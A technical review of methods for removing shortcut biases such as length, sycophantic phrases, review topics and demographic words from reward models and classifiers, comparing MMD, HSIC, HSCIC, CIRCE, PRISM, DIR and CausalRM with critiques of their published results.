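For length, Wang and colleagues used the Alpaca preference data, which contain pairs of responses to general instructions. They trained reward models with 10, 20 or 30 length bins and five values of λ from 0.1 to 100. With four values of β for each reward model, this produced 60 language models. For comparison, they trained 56 models without an MMD penalty, varying β, the learning rate and the size of a simple deduction for length. They compared each model's responses with those of the fine-tuned model it had started from:

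score = 50 + 100 · (wins − losses) / number of comparisons

They call this a win rate, but it exaggerates how far a model's score is from 50. A model with 60 wins, 30 losses and 10 ties scores 80, but it would score 65 if each tie counted as half a win.

The results appear only as plots. Both MMD penalties had higher smoothed curves than the deduction for length. They also did better on the Pareto front, which contains the models that no other model beats on both quality and brevity. The Pareto comparison favours MMD, though, because its 60 models came from 15 differently trained reward models, while the 56 models with the length deduction apparently shared one, so MMD had more chances of including a good reward model by luck. The smoothed curves are less affected by this because they average over many models.

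Wang and colleagues also sampled 50 responses to each prompt and ranked them by score. Reward models with a larger λ ranked shorter responses higher, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a reduction in length bias. This is correct only until length makes no difference to the score. Beyond that point, the reward model prefers short answers. Some long answers are also better because they are more complete. If longer responses are better on average, even a perfect judge of quality would give the bins different distributions of scores, and the marginal penalty would discourage this correct difference.

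### Topics in reviews

The task in the third experiment was to classify business reviews from Yelp, film reviews from IMDB and shoe reviews from Amazon as positive or negative. Wang and colleagues filtered the training data so that all the positive reviews mentioned one concept, such as food in the Yelp reviews. They turned each review into a preference pair, with the correct classification as the chosen response and the incorrect one as the rejected response.

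They measured accuracy separately on reviews with and without each concept. A third measure, Bias@C, is positive if the model leans towards "positive" when the concept is present and negative if it leans the other way. Each cell of the table gives accuracy with the concept, accuracy without it, and the average size of Bias@C ignoring its sign. The figures average the published results for the three concepts in each dataset:

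| Dataset | Ordinary training | Marginal penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70.1% / 69.0% / 13.9 | 97.7% / 97.2% / 3.8 | 98.6% / 98.1% / 0.6 |
| IMDB | 73.9% / 74.4% / 18.2 | 88.0% / 87.9% / 11.7 | 57.6% / 60.6% / 6.2 |
| Amazon | 67.0% / 59.5% / 9.9 | 65.3% / 58.3% / 2.3 | 82.4% / 84.2% / 1.8 |

Both penalties reduced the bias on every dataset, by as much as 97% for the concept of price on Yelp, but their effects on accuracy varied. On IMDB, the conditional penalty lowered accuracy from about 74% to around 60%, not far above random guessing between two answers. Low bias at that accuracy is weak evidence that the penalty worked, because a model that guessed at random would have no bias. The marginal penalty raised accuracy on IMDB to 88% but removed only about a third of the bias. On Amazon, it removed most of the bias and slightly lowered accuracy.

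Swings of 14 to 29 points in both directions are larger than one would expect from a change in the penalty alone. Unstable reinforcement learning could account for part of the differences, but Wang and colleagues do not report how much results varied between runs for this experiment. They also set λ separately for each dataset and variant, from 0.1 to 3. They leave the trade-off between bias and accuracy for future work.

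In the first two experiments, the phrase and the length are properties of the response, whereas the concept in this experiment is a property of the review, which is part of the prompt. The chosen and rejected responses therefore always share the same concept, and exactly half the responses in every group are chosen. A sound reward model satisfies both penalties, but a bad one can satisfy them too.

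Suppose a reward model ignores sentiment. If a review mentions food, the model gives the answer "positive" a score of 1 and "negative" a score of 0, and it does the reverse for all other reviews. Suppose also that the groups are defined by the concept, here whether a review mentions food, and that the penalty applies to the scores. Each review comes with both answers, so half the scores in each group are 1 and half are 0. The marginal penalty is therefore exactly zero, even though the model uses only the shortcut.

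The conditional penalty can detect this model only if the shortcut fails more often in one group than in the other. If a quarter of the food reviews are negative and all of the other reviews are negative, the model gives the chosen answer a score of 1 in 75% of the food reviews and 100% of the others. At a bandwidth of 1, MMD² between the chosen responses is then only 0.05. If the shortcut failed equally often in both groups, MMD² would be zero.

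A penalty on the representation would not have this blind spot, because any representation that encoded the concept would be distributed differently in the two groups. The marginal penalty's large effect on Yelp is hard to explain if it compared only the scores. Either Wang and colleagues applied it to the representation, as their text suggests, or something else in the training changed the results.

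### Demographic groups

For the last experiment, Wang and colleagues selected 35,567 examples from HH-RLHF that contained words for age, gender or race, such as "elderly", "woman" or "hispanic", and sorted them into 60 demographic bins. They tested the trained language models on Discrim-eval, a dataset from Anthropic. It covers 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether a patient should have priority for a kidney transplant, and "yes" is always the favourable outcome.

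The explicit questions state the person's age, gender and race. With nine ages, three genders and five races, they number 9,450. The implicit questions state the age but only suggest gender and race through a name, such as Wei Li or Carlos Reyes. A statistical model then estimates how strongly each attribute affects the decisions. Lower coefficients indicate less discrimination:

| Attribute | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | Marginal penalty | Conditional penalty |
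|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, explicit | 0.003 | 0.032 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Race, explicit | 0.002 | 0.016 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Age, explicit | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Gender, implicit | 0.227 | 0.181 | 0.070 | 0.264 |
| Race, implicit | 0.251 | 0.230 | 0.213 | 0.181 |
| Age, implicit | 0.523 | 0.261 | 0.036 | 0.060 |
| Published average | 0.171 | 0.121 | 0.058 | 0.084 |

The marginal penalty halved the average discrimination coefficient, and the conditional penalty reduced it by about 30%. The conditional penalty's improvement comes entirely from age in the implicit questions. The other five coefficients average 0.093 with ordinary training and 0.095 with the conditional penalty, and the coefficient for gender in the implicit questions rose from 0.181 to 0.264. The published average for the conditional penalty is 0.084, but the published entries average 0.089. The marginal penalty's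 improvement is broader, since its other five coefficients average 0.062, although the coefficient for race in the implicit questions hardly changed.

The implicit questions are a demanding test because the names in them are not on the word lists that defined the bins. A lower gender coefficient on these questions means that the penalty's effect carried over from words to names, which happened with the marginal penalty but not the conditional one.

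Wang and colleagues checked whether the penalty made the language models less useful in general. They used GPT-4o to compare these models' responses to 1,000 queries sampled from the HH-RLHF test set with those of the model trained on ordinary rewards. The penalty had little effect on the win rate.

The two variants rank in the opposite order from the sycophancy experiment. This fits the theory, because HH-RLHF annotators read real responses and then chose between them, so the text probably caused the label. But the confirmation is weak, because it comes from a single experiment and one coefficient accounts for much of the difference.

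### Tests by other researchers

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, repeated two of the experiments with a small network trained on embeddings from BERT. They improved the sycophancy data by including prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer. In training, they added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response in 80% of the prompts where the user was right, and to the rejected response in 20% of those where the user was wrong. In the concept data, positive shoe reviews went with colour and negative ones with size. They then varied these links in the test data and recorded each model's worst accuracy:

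| Reward model | Sycophancy | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47% | 31% |
| MMD penalty | 54% | 34% |
| Ng and colleagues' method | 63% | 60% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

The penalty helped somewhat with the phrase but hardly at all with the concepts, where it did worse than random scores, even though Ng and colleagues chose the best-performing of five values of λ. This poor result is expected when the penalty applies to scores but the attribute belongs to the prompt. The method also requires exceptions to the link between concept and sentiment, and the training data contained none. As in the IMDB results, low bias was not a sign of quality, since the random scores had the lowest Bias@C of all. A small network on top of BERT is a much weaker reward model than a fine-tuned Llama-3, so the accuracies may not carry over, but the argument about prompts and responses does not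 depend on model size.

A second test used a larger model and gave a better result. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) put "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected responses in HH-RLHF, and trained reward models based on Qwen2.5-7B. In the test data, the phrase appeared on 30% of both kinds, so it did not indicate which response was chosen. On dialogues like the training data, the ordinary reward model's accuracy was 59.2%, and the MMD penalty raised it to 67.1%. The ordinary model reached 70.6% when trained without the added phrase. On four other datasets, average accuracy was 53.9% for the ordinary model, 57.9% with the penalty and 59.7% for the ordinary model trained without the phrase. In both cases, the penalty recovered 69% of the lost accuracy.

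InfoRM, which compresses the representation without using attribute labels, did almost as well, with 66.8% and 57.3%. Yang, Yang and colleagues' own method, which also needs no attribute labels, reached 70.6% and 61.2%. For length, the penalty improved the accuracy of mathematics reward models by only about one point. Yang, Yang and colleagues did not use the penalised reward models to train a language model, so no outside test covers the full procedure that produced the 19.78%.

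Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, left the MMD penalty out of their comparison because its code was not public. They criticise it for matching the scores of chosen and rejected responses, which could make good and bad answers score alike. Neither variant does this. The marginal penalty compares attribute bins, and the conditional one compares them separately within the chosen and rejected responses. However, the criticism partly applies to the marginal penalty when the attribute is correlated with the label.

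Li and colleagues' results also show that an added phrase does less harm when its link to the label is weaker. They added "Yes, you are right." to 80% of the examples in a general preference dataset, placing it on the chosen response 70% of the time. An ordinary reward model then had an accuracy of 86.4% on unaltered test pairs and 79.7% when every rejected response began with the phrase. With the phrase in 40% of the examples, the accuracies were 84.4% and 82.6%. A penalty can help much less there than in data where four fifths of the chosen responses contain the phrase.

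In all these tests, the developer knew the attribute in advance. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists several attributes that a reward model may favour, including the number of characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and markers for bold text. Each would need its own bins and loss term. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) gives the reward model an extra training signal for how closely a response follows the prompt's intention, so the developer doesn't have to name the attributes. For a nine-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by 3.6% over ordinary training.

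## Response length and combined attributes: where discrete groups fall short

The penalty compares discrete groups, so Wang and colleagues sorted responses into up to 30 length bins and 60 demographic ones. But length varies continuously, so the developer has to choose where to divide it, and a dozen yes-or-no attributes together define thousands of groups, most with few or no examples.

### What bins hide

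Suppose response lengths are spread evenly between 0 and 400 words, and the developer cuts them into four bins of 100. Let the reward model's score be the remainder when the length is divided by 100, so responses of 30, 130, 230 and 330 words all score 30. The scores in every bin are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so the MMD between any two bins is zero. Yet length alone determines the score, and a language model trained on this score would learn to write responses of 99, 199, 299 or 399 words.

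The penalty tests whether the score is independent of the bin, which is a weaker condition than independence of length. Other simple summaries of length have different blind spots. In each row of this table, the score depends on nothing but length:

| Score | MMD between the four bins | Correlation with length | Pairs in which the longer response scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length itself | Above zero | 1 | 100% |
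| Length modulo 100 | Zero | 0.25 | 62.5% |
| cos(2π · length / 100), a wave that repeats every 100 words | Zero | 0 | 50% |
| Highest at 200 words, falling evenly on both sides | Above zero | 0 | 50% |

A real reward model is unlikely to learn a sudden drop at every bin edge, since that would not help it predict preferences. A score that rises steadily with length would be penalised, because it would differ between bins. The penalty misses only patterns that rise and fall again inside each bin, and narrower bins leave less room for them. If the remainder pattern repeated in each of 60 bins, the longer response would score higher in only 50.8% of pairs.

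### The cost of narrower bins

With M bins there are M(M − 1)/2 pairs of bins to compare, so 60 bins give 1,770 pairs. If each response is equally likely to fall in any bin, a batch of 128 has about two responses per bin. On average, 7 bins would be empty and 15 would hold a single response. The unbiased estimate of MMD² needs at least two responses in each bin, which leaves about 700 usable pairs.

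Including self-pairs avoids that problem but inflates every comparison. With two responses in every bin and an average similarity of 0.6 between different scores, the self-pairs add 0.4 to each comparison, so the sum over all 1,770 pairs of bins would average about 700 even if length had no influence. The network could reduce this sum only by moving all the scores closer together, which conflicts with ranking the responses. Comparing each bin with the whole batch, as Louizos and colleagues do, cuts the comparisons to 60 but still leaves two responses per bin.

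Pairwise comparison also ignores the order of the bins. Suppose one reward model gives responses in four bins, from shortest to longest, the scores 0, 1, 2 and 3, and another gives them 1, 3, 0 and 2. The first model's scores rise steadily with length and the second's vary erratically, but with a bandwidth of 1 the summed MMD² is 7.80 for both. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which can take a continuous attribute, distinguishes them. With Gaussian kernels on both bin number and score, HSIC² is 0.119 for the steady rise and 0.041 for the erratic pattern. Since length bias is usually a steady trend, a measure that treats neighbouring lengths as similar gives a stronger signal, and it can pool evidence from responses of 140, 150 and 160 words.

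### Combining attributes

Ten yes-or-no attributes define 2¹⁰ = 1,024 groups and 523,776 pairs of groups. If each attribute applied to half the examples, independently of the others, a dataset the size of the Waterbirds training set (4,795 images) would average between four and five examples per group, and about ten groups would be empty. If each applied to a fifth of the examples, about 538 groups would be empty, more than half. Separating the examples by label as well would double the number of groups.

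A developer could instead add ten separate penalties, one for each attribute. This takes only ten comparisons, but it can miss a reward model that relies on a combination of attributes. Suppose half of all responses are long, half contain a list, and the two properties are unrelated. A reward model that gives 1 to responses with both properties or neither, and 0 to the rest, has an average score of one half for long responses, short responses, responses with lists and responses without. The penalties for length and lists are both zero, even though the two attributes together determine the score.

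### Empty groups

An empty combination of label and attribute undermines both ways of correcting for unequal shares of each label. Suppose the Waterbirds training set lacked its 56 images of waterbirds on land. If bird and background were independent, such images would make up 16% of the data, but weighting cannot create them when there are none. After weighting, waterbirds would still appear in none of the land images and in 22% of the water images. A representation that recorded only the type of bird would therefore differ between the two backgrounds, and the weighted penalty would discourage the network from learning it.

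When the training set has no waterbirds on land, a conditional penalty can only compare landbirds on the two backgrounds. A classifier could then predict "waterbird" when it detects both a waterbird and water, and "landbird" otherwise. It would label every training image correctly and the penalty would be zero, but it would misclassify every waterbird on land.

Zheng and Makar state that without strong assumptions or more data, no learning method will generalise to combinations missing from the training data. SCER relied on such an assumption when a combination of colour and label was missing. Continuous attributes have the same problem, but it is harder to see. If no rejected response exceeds 300 words, a kernel method will still return a number for longer rejected responses, but that number is an extrapolation.

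### Mislabelled groups

Random errors in the recorded attribute make two groups look more alike than they are. If a fraction e of each of two equal groups is mislabelled, the difference between the groups' average kernel functions shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e, so MMD² shrinks by a factor of (1 − 2e)². An error rate of 10% reduces the penalty to 64% of its true value, and a rate of 25% reduces it to a quarter. The penalty is still zero only when the true groups match, so a larger λ can compensate, but it also adds noise.

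Errors do more damage when one combination is rare. Suppose 5% of the backgrounds in Waterbirds were recorded wrongly. About 53 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water would be recorded as on land, along with 53 of the 56 that really are on land, so half of the recorded group would be wrong. The MMD² between backgrounds among waterbirds would fall to a quarter of its true value. The weight of each image in the rare group would fall from 14.7 to 7.5, and half of the group's total weight would go to images with water backgrounds.

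A larger λ does not help if the annotators' errors depend on the content. If they mostly misjudge the background in blurred pictures, for example, the recorded groups will differ in blur, and the penalty will discourage the network from using any feature related to blur.

### Selecting the attributes that matter

Zheng and Makar reduce the number of combinations by discarding attributes that can't act as shortcuts. Their running example is diabetic retinopathy, a disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the retina. A high sugar intake makes the disease more likely but probably doesn't change the photograph in any other way, so a network can't detect it separately from the disease. Camera quality does change the photograph and may correlate with the disease in the training data, so a network could use it as a shortcut.

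Zheng and Makar's method keeps an attribute only if it passes two tests. The attribute must be related to the label when the other attributes are held fixed, and the image must contain information about it when the label and the other attributes are held fixed. The second test is unreliable on raw pixels because it loses power as the number of dimensions grows. Zheng and Makar therefore train a network on half of the data to predict all the attributes from the image, and run the second test on the network's predictions for the other half.

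They tried this on bird pictures with twelve recorded attributes, of which only the background and a simulated camera fault (small black patches) affected the image. The method picked out exactly those two in all ten simulations. When they tested the raw images instead, they found both in one simulation and only one in the other nine. Using two attributes instead of twelve reduces the number of combinations of attributes and label from 8,192 to 8.

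The selected attributes may still be continuous or have many values, so Zheng and Makar replace both the weights and the group comparison in Makar and colleagues' penalty. To get the weights, they shuffle the labels, which breaks any link with the attributes, and train a classifier to tell shuffled examples from real ones. An example's weight is the classifier's odds that it is shuffled. If a combination of label and attributes makes up 5% of the real data and 25% of the shuffled data, the odds are 5 to 1, so the weight is 5, the same as in the earlier formula. The new penalty is a weighted HSIC between the representation and all the selected attributes at once, which doesn't require dividing the examples into groups.

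They also keep the rule of discarding badly matched models before choosing the best performer. A model fails if its HSIC on the validation data exceeds the 99.9th percentile of 100 values computed with shuffled attributes. A hundred values are too few to estimate that percentile precisely, so in effect a model fails when its HSIC exceeds nearly all of them.

On the birds, the full method had the highest AUROC when the test data reversed both correlations, and it did about as well as the best alternatives on data like the training set. Using all twelve attributes in the weights and the penalty gave less robust models. The evidence from retinal photographs is weaker. The label had five grades of severity, and black patches coincided with the absence of disease 90% of the time. With the correlation reversed, AUROC was 0.72 for the full method, 0.69 for ordinary training and 0.68 for weighting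 alone, but the full method's figure has a standard error of 0.026.

Zheng and Makar caution that selecting attributes may be wrong for fairness applications, where a developer may want invariance to a particular characteristic whether or not the tests select it. They largely leave the effect of selecting the wrong attributes to future work.

### One penalty for several attributes

*MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) extended the mutual-information penalty to several attributes. Its encoder splits its output into one block for the task and one for each attribute. A single network estimates the mutual information between the task block and all the attribute blocks joined, so each new attribute requires another block but no new comparison.

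In two experiments, 90% of the training images in each class had a particular value of each of two attributes. The task was to tell younger from older people using brain scans, with sex and the source of the scan as attributes, or to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, with sex and age as attributes. A third experiment created a correlation only with sex and left age and other lung diseases as they occurred in the collection. Each cell gives accuracy on test data with the correlations reversed, then on balanced data:

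| Method | Brain scans | X-rays, two attributes | X-rays, three attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 27.2% / 70.2% | 42.6% / 64.0% | 57.4% / 71.5% |
| Rebalancing | 81.9% / 87.3% | 70.3% / 76.4% | 69.4% / 71.4% |
| Distance correlation | 41.7% / 73.4% | 42.2% / 69.0% | 54.9% / 70.9% |
| Mutual information, one attribute at a time | 45.7% / 58.9% | 51.0% / 71.4% | – |
| Mutual information, all attributes together | 82.8% / 82.6% | 70.4% / 76.5% | 70.2% / 72.9% |

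The penalty for a single attribute did badly because it removed only one of two shortcuts, and the network could still use the other. The joint penalty did much better, but it hardly improved on rebalancing, which was almost five points more accurate on the balanced brain scans. Fay and colleagues note that rebalancing by resampling more than tripled the size of their training set, with a matching increase in training time. Distance correlation failed without rebalancing, as it did on the X-rays in Müller and Berens's benchmark.

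On its own, the joint penalty gave 54.0% on the reversed brain scans, close to guessing. The result in the table also required learned weights for the attribute blocks and a rule that rescales the losses so that the easy attributes don't dominate training. Fay and colleagues tested at most three attributes, all named in advance.

### Conditional independence without groups

HSIC can replace a marginal penalty when the attribute is continuous. A conditional penalty is harder, because if the label is also a continuous quantity, such as a quality rating, practically no two examples share one. Park and Muandet defined a conditional version of HSIC, called HSCIC, in *A Measure-Theoretic Approach to Kernel Conditional Mean Embeddings* (2020). For a prediction Ŷ, an attribute Z and a conditioning variable S, its value at s is

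HSCIC(s) = ‖ μ(Ŷ, Z given S = s) − μ(Ŷ given S = s) ⊗ μ(Z given S = s) ‖

where each μ is the average of the kernel functions over the examples with S = s, and ⊗ combines the two separate averages into what the joint one would be under independence. In other words, it is the MMD between true and mismatched pairs among examples with the same s. With a suitable kernel, it is zero for practically every s only if Ŷ and Z are independent given S.

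Few examples have exactly the value s, so the three averages must also include examples with nearby values. Kernel ridge regression weights each example by how close its value of S is to s. The weights decline gradually with distance from s instead of dropping to zero at the edge of a bin, and the bandwidth of the kernel on S determines how far they extend.

In *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*, Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues (2022) used HSCIC as a training penalty, noting that the MMD penalty of Veitch and colleagues works only in discrete settings. They require only that the distribution of predictions stay the same among cases with the same observed characteristics. This is weaker than requiring each individual prediction to be invariant, which Fawkes and Evans showed no independence condition can ensure. Quinzan and colleagues prove that a conditional independence is enough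 for the weaker requirement if the causal graph is known and the observed values determine the relevant unobserved factors, though data can't confirm the second assumption.

Penalties such as HSCIC can enforce a condition much stricter than invariance to the attribute. In one experiment on simple pictures of shapes, the attribute was the shape's horizontal position. The penalty pushed the prediction to be independent of horizontal position, scale, colour and orientation together, given the shape and its vertical position. With the penalty at zero, the predictor could no longer respond to colour, even though nobody had identified colour as a shortcut. This helps explain why Quinzan and colleagues find that driving HSCIC to zero usually makes predictions too poor to be useful.

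To choose the penalty's weight, the developer therefore trains a model without the penalty, decides how much performance to give up (a five-point drop in accuracy, say), and searches for the largest weight that stays within that limit. The two-step validation of Makar and colleagues starts from invariance instead. Starting from a limit on lost performance guarantees a usable model, but that model may remain far from invariant.

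To measure invariance, Quinzan and colleagues change the attribute many times for each case, compute the variance of the predictions, and average it over the cases. This requires data from a known causal model. On simulated data, the variance fell as the penalty's weight rose, even with attributes of 10 and 50 dimensions, which no practical set of bins could cover. On census data, with income as the label and gender and age as the attributes, they entered age as a number instead of dividing it into groups. As the weight rose, accuracy fell at first and then stayed level, while the variance continued to fall. However, the true causal model is unknown for the census data, so they measured the variance in a model they had estimated.

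### One regression before training

HSCIC needs three regressions, and two of them involve the network's output, which changes at every training step. The program has to repeat those two on every batch, with only the examples in that batch. Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, found a way to do with one. Their penalty, CIRCE (Conditional Independence Regression Covariance), rests on a result that Daudin published in 1980. A representation φ(X) is independent of Z given Y exactly when

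E[ g(φ(X)) · ( h(Z, Y) − E[h(Z, Y) given Y] ) ] = 0

for all functions g and h with finite variance. The bracket is a residual, the part of h that the label doesn't predict. It doesn't involve the network, so the program can estimate it before training starts.

In an example with four responses, two have a quality rating of 1 and lengths of 90 and 110 words, and two have a rating of 2 and lengths of 190 and 210 words. A regression of length on rating predicts 100 and 200, leaving residuals of −10, 10, −10 and 10. A marginal penalty would discourage a representation that records only the rating (1, 1, 2, 2), because its covariance with length is 25, but CIRCE would not discourage it, because its average product with the residuals is zero. CIRCE would penalise a representation that records length in hundreds of words (0.9, 1.1, 1.9, 2.1), because its average product with the residuals is 1.

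The full procedure uses kernel features of Z instead of Z itself:

1. Before training, set aside some data and fit a kernel ridge regression that predicts the features of Z from Y.
2. For each training batch, subtract the predicted features from the actual ones to get a residual ρ for every example.
3. Add γ times the following penalty to the prediction loss, where B is the batch size and the sum runs over all pairs of examples:

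CIRCE = 1/(B(B − 1)) · Σ k(φᵢ, φⱼ) · k(yᵢ, yⱼ) · ⟨ρᵢ, ρⱼ⟩

The sum is large when examples with similar representations and similar labels also have similar residuals.

The error of this estimate shrinks at best like 1/√B + 1/M^¼, where M is the number of examples set aside. Halving the second term takes sixteen times as many of these examples. But they are needed only once, which is why Pogodin and colleagues could use 5,898 of them in one experiment with batches of 1,024.

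Pogodin and colleagues compared CIRCE with HSCIC and with the generalised covariance measure (GCM), which correlates residuals of the attribute itself, without kernel features. On simulated data with a label of up to 20 dimensions, HSCIC got worse as the dimension grew and failed completely at 20, while CIRCE kept the best balance between accuracy and invariance. In two simpler simulations, all three penalties removed nearly all of the attribute's influence but made predictions less accurate. In one of these simulations, the squared error rose from 0.027 to about 1.17. If the target was among the variables they had scaled to a variance of 1, a model that always predicted the average would have had a lower error.

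The image experiments tested whether the models still worked when the correlation disappeared. In the first, a network had to find the vertical position of a shape, which was correlated with its horizontal position in training. When the relation was linear, CIRCE and GCM both did well and HSCIC did worse. In a second version, the shape's horizontal position depended on the square of the recorded attribute. The attribute's plain residuals are uncorrelated with their squares when they are distributed symmetrically around zero, so GCM had almost nothing to detect. CIRCE did best there because its kernel features include squares and higher powers. On photographs of faces, with the camera angle as the label and the angle of the light as the attribute, CIRCE had only a small advantage over HSCIC. CIRCE assumes that the label and attribute have fairly few dimensions, and it enforces only conditional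 independence, so it suits tasks where the label causes the input.

### Linear correlation in reward models

Reward models have several continuous shortcuts at once. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) propose PRISM, a method that uses groups in the algebraic sense. A group in this sense is a set of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as making a response longer or shorter, or its tone warmer or cooler. The theory averages a kernel over all the transformations, so two versions of a response that differ only in length or tone count as the same.

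The implementation is simpler. For each response, a program records its length in characters and its lexical diversity (distinct words as a share of all words), and GPT-4o rates its sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness from 0 to 10. Including helpfulness is odd, since a reward model should usually reward it. The training loss is

average of −log sigmoid( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) − λ₁K ) + λ₂ · sum over features of (correlation between score and feature)²

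K is close to 1 when the two responses have similar features and close to 0 when they differ. It raises the margin the model needs on pairs where length or flattery can't explain the annotator's choice, so those pairs have more influence on training. The effect is small because λ₁ never exceeds 0.1, which limits the increase in a pair's influence to about 10%.

The other term, computed over each batch, penalises only linear correlation. It needs no bins and uses small batches efficiently. It would detect a steady preference for long responses, but not a preference for responses of about 200 words in the example with lengths from 0 to 400, because the rise on one side cancels the fall on the other.

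Ye and colleagues report correlations close to zero between PRISM's scores and length, tone and sycophancy, whereas an ordinary reward model's scores correlated strongly with length. This shows that the penalty reduced what it measures, but the scores could still depend on these attributes non-linearly. On RewardBench, PRISM reached 87.8%, compared with 84.7% for an ordinary model from the project that supplied its training data and 87.0% for the best competing method of the same size. On RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads a reward model, it averaged 71.0% against 70.1% for the next best. Style evidently still influenced its scores, because on that benchmark's hard pairs, where the worse response has the more elaborate style, PRISM scored 46.9%, below the 50% of random guessing and another model's 53.0%.

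### Longer or shorter

Li and colleagues criticise linear correlation as too simple, and their own method, DIR, penalises mutual information, which covers any kind of dependence. However, they found it very difficult to predict a response's exact length from the reward model's internal representation, so they used only whether the chosen response in each pair is longer than the rejected one.

A small classifier q tries to predict this fact b from H, the difference between the two responses' representations. The penalty is

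average of log q(b given H) − average of log q(b′ given H)

where b′ comes from a randomly chosen pair in the batch. If H reveals which response is longer, the classifier gives the true answer a higher probability than a random one, and the penalty is positive. When q is accurate, this is an upper bound on the mutual information, so pushing it down also limits the true value. The estimate that Müller and Berens used was a lower bound, which gives no such assurance.

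Recording only whether a response is the longer of its pair discards all other information about length. A pair of 100 and 110 words counts the same as one of 100 and 1,000, and a preference for medium-length responses can go undetected. However, a yes-or-no attribute is easy to estimate, and comparing two responses to the same prompt stops a reward model from reducing the penalty by lowering all its scores for prompts that attract long answers.

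On RM-Bench, the correlation between score and length fell modestly, from 0.533 to 0.468, so length still accounted for 22% of the variance in scores, down from 28%. The chosen responses in the training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones, so the ordinary model can't have learned to prefer length simply from annotators choosing longer answers. A language model trained with DIR's scores wrote 679 tokens on average, compared with 754 before training, and its average over nine tests of knowledge and reasoning rose from 62.8% to 66.2%. About three quarters of that gain came from one trivia test.

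DIR worked better on yes-or-no attributes. In the data where 80% of the examples contained "Yes, you are right.", the ordinary reward model lost 6.7 points of accuracy when the phrase moved to the rejected responses, while DIR lost 1.0. In another test, an ordinary model scored bold text higher than the same text without bold 89.0% of the time, and DIR reduced this to 51.2%. Deleting the training examples that caused this bias reduced it to 49.0%, but also lowered accuracy on RewardBench.

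Li and colleagues also combined two attributes, giving each its own classifier and penalty instead of crossing them into groups. In this experiment, 40% of the examples contained the phrase:

| Penalty | Correlation of score with length | Accuracy with the phrase on rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.481 | 82.6% |
| Length only | 0.424 | – |
| Sycophancy only | – | 88.6% |
| Both | 0.445 | 84.4% |

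Each penalty helped less when the two were combined than it did alone, and less than a third of the gain from the sycophancy penalty remained. When 80% of the examples contained the phrase, however, the combination kept most of that gain, at 85.1% compared with 86.2% for the sycophancy penalty alone and 79.7% with neither penalty. Two separate penalties can't rule out a score that depends on length and flattery jointly, and Li and colleagues did not test for one.

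## Learned factors and matched pairs: alternatives to comparing groups

Sorting examples into bins loses detail, and combining several attributes leaves most groups nearly empty. Two other approaches avoid groups. In the first, the reward model learns which part of its own representation to ignore, without anyone having to name an attribute. In the second, training compares two versions of the same input.

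### Two blocks and an adversary

Yang, Yang and colleagues call their method CausalRM. It starts from the embedding that a language model computes for a prompt and a response. An encoder turns this embedding into a causal block of 128 numbers, meant to contain what determines quality, and a non-causal block of 512 numbers, meant to contain everything else, such as length and style. Training then combines four parts:

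- The reward head, a single linear layer, computes the score from the causal block alone and learns from the usual preference loss.
- An adversary, also a linear layer, tries to predict the annotator's choice from the non-causal block, while gradient reversal trains the encoder to make it fail.
- A decoder reconstructs the original embedding from both blocks together, which discourages the encoder from discarding information.
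- A penalty keeps each block close to a standard normal distribution, which limits how much information it can carry.

The adversary in Müller and Berens's benchmark removed the attribute from the representation that the classifier used, whereas CausalRM's removes information about preferences from the block that the reward head never receives.

This objective doesn't refer to length or any other shortcut. Suppose annotators chose the longer response in two thirds of the training pairs. Length then helps to predict their choices, so the preference loss favours encoding it in the causal block, and the adversary pushes it out of the non-causal one. The decoder needs length in one of the two blocks. Only the limit on information discourages encoding it in the causal block, and that limit applies equally to real signs of quality. In theory, then, a shortcut that predicts preferences well in the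 training data should end up in the block that determines the score.

### The comparison with MMD on length

Yang, Yang and colleagues compared CausalRM with an MMD penalty and with a method designed for length. In the latter, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave the reward model two linear heads, one for quality and one for length. The sum of their outputs predicts the annotator's choice. On each batch, training also minimises

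|correlation of quality score with length| − correlation of length score with length

and pushes the two heads' weight vectors towards a right angle. The developer discards the length head before reinforcement learning.

For the comparison, Yang, Yang and colleagues trained models to prefer correct solutions to mathematics problems. They sorted the preferred solutions in the test data into buckets by length, averaged the normalised scores in each bucket, and took the standard deviation of these averages:

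| Reward model | Spread across length buckets | Accuracy, same sources as training | Accuracy, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 67.9% | 83.0% |
| ODIN | 0.12 | 68.8% | 83.2% |
| MMD penalty on length | 0.09 | 69.3% | 83.6% |
| CausalRM | 0.03 | 70.1% | 85.6% |

CausalRM had the flattest scores, even though it was the only one of the three remedies for which length was not specified as the target. It was more accurate than MMD by 0.8 points on familiar sources and 2.0 points on new ones.

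However, the spread is an imperfect measure of length bias. Harder problems tend to need longer solutions, and adding a constant to all the scores for one problem changes the spread without changing how the model ranks solutions to that problem.

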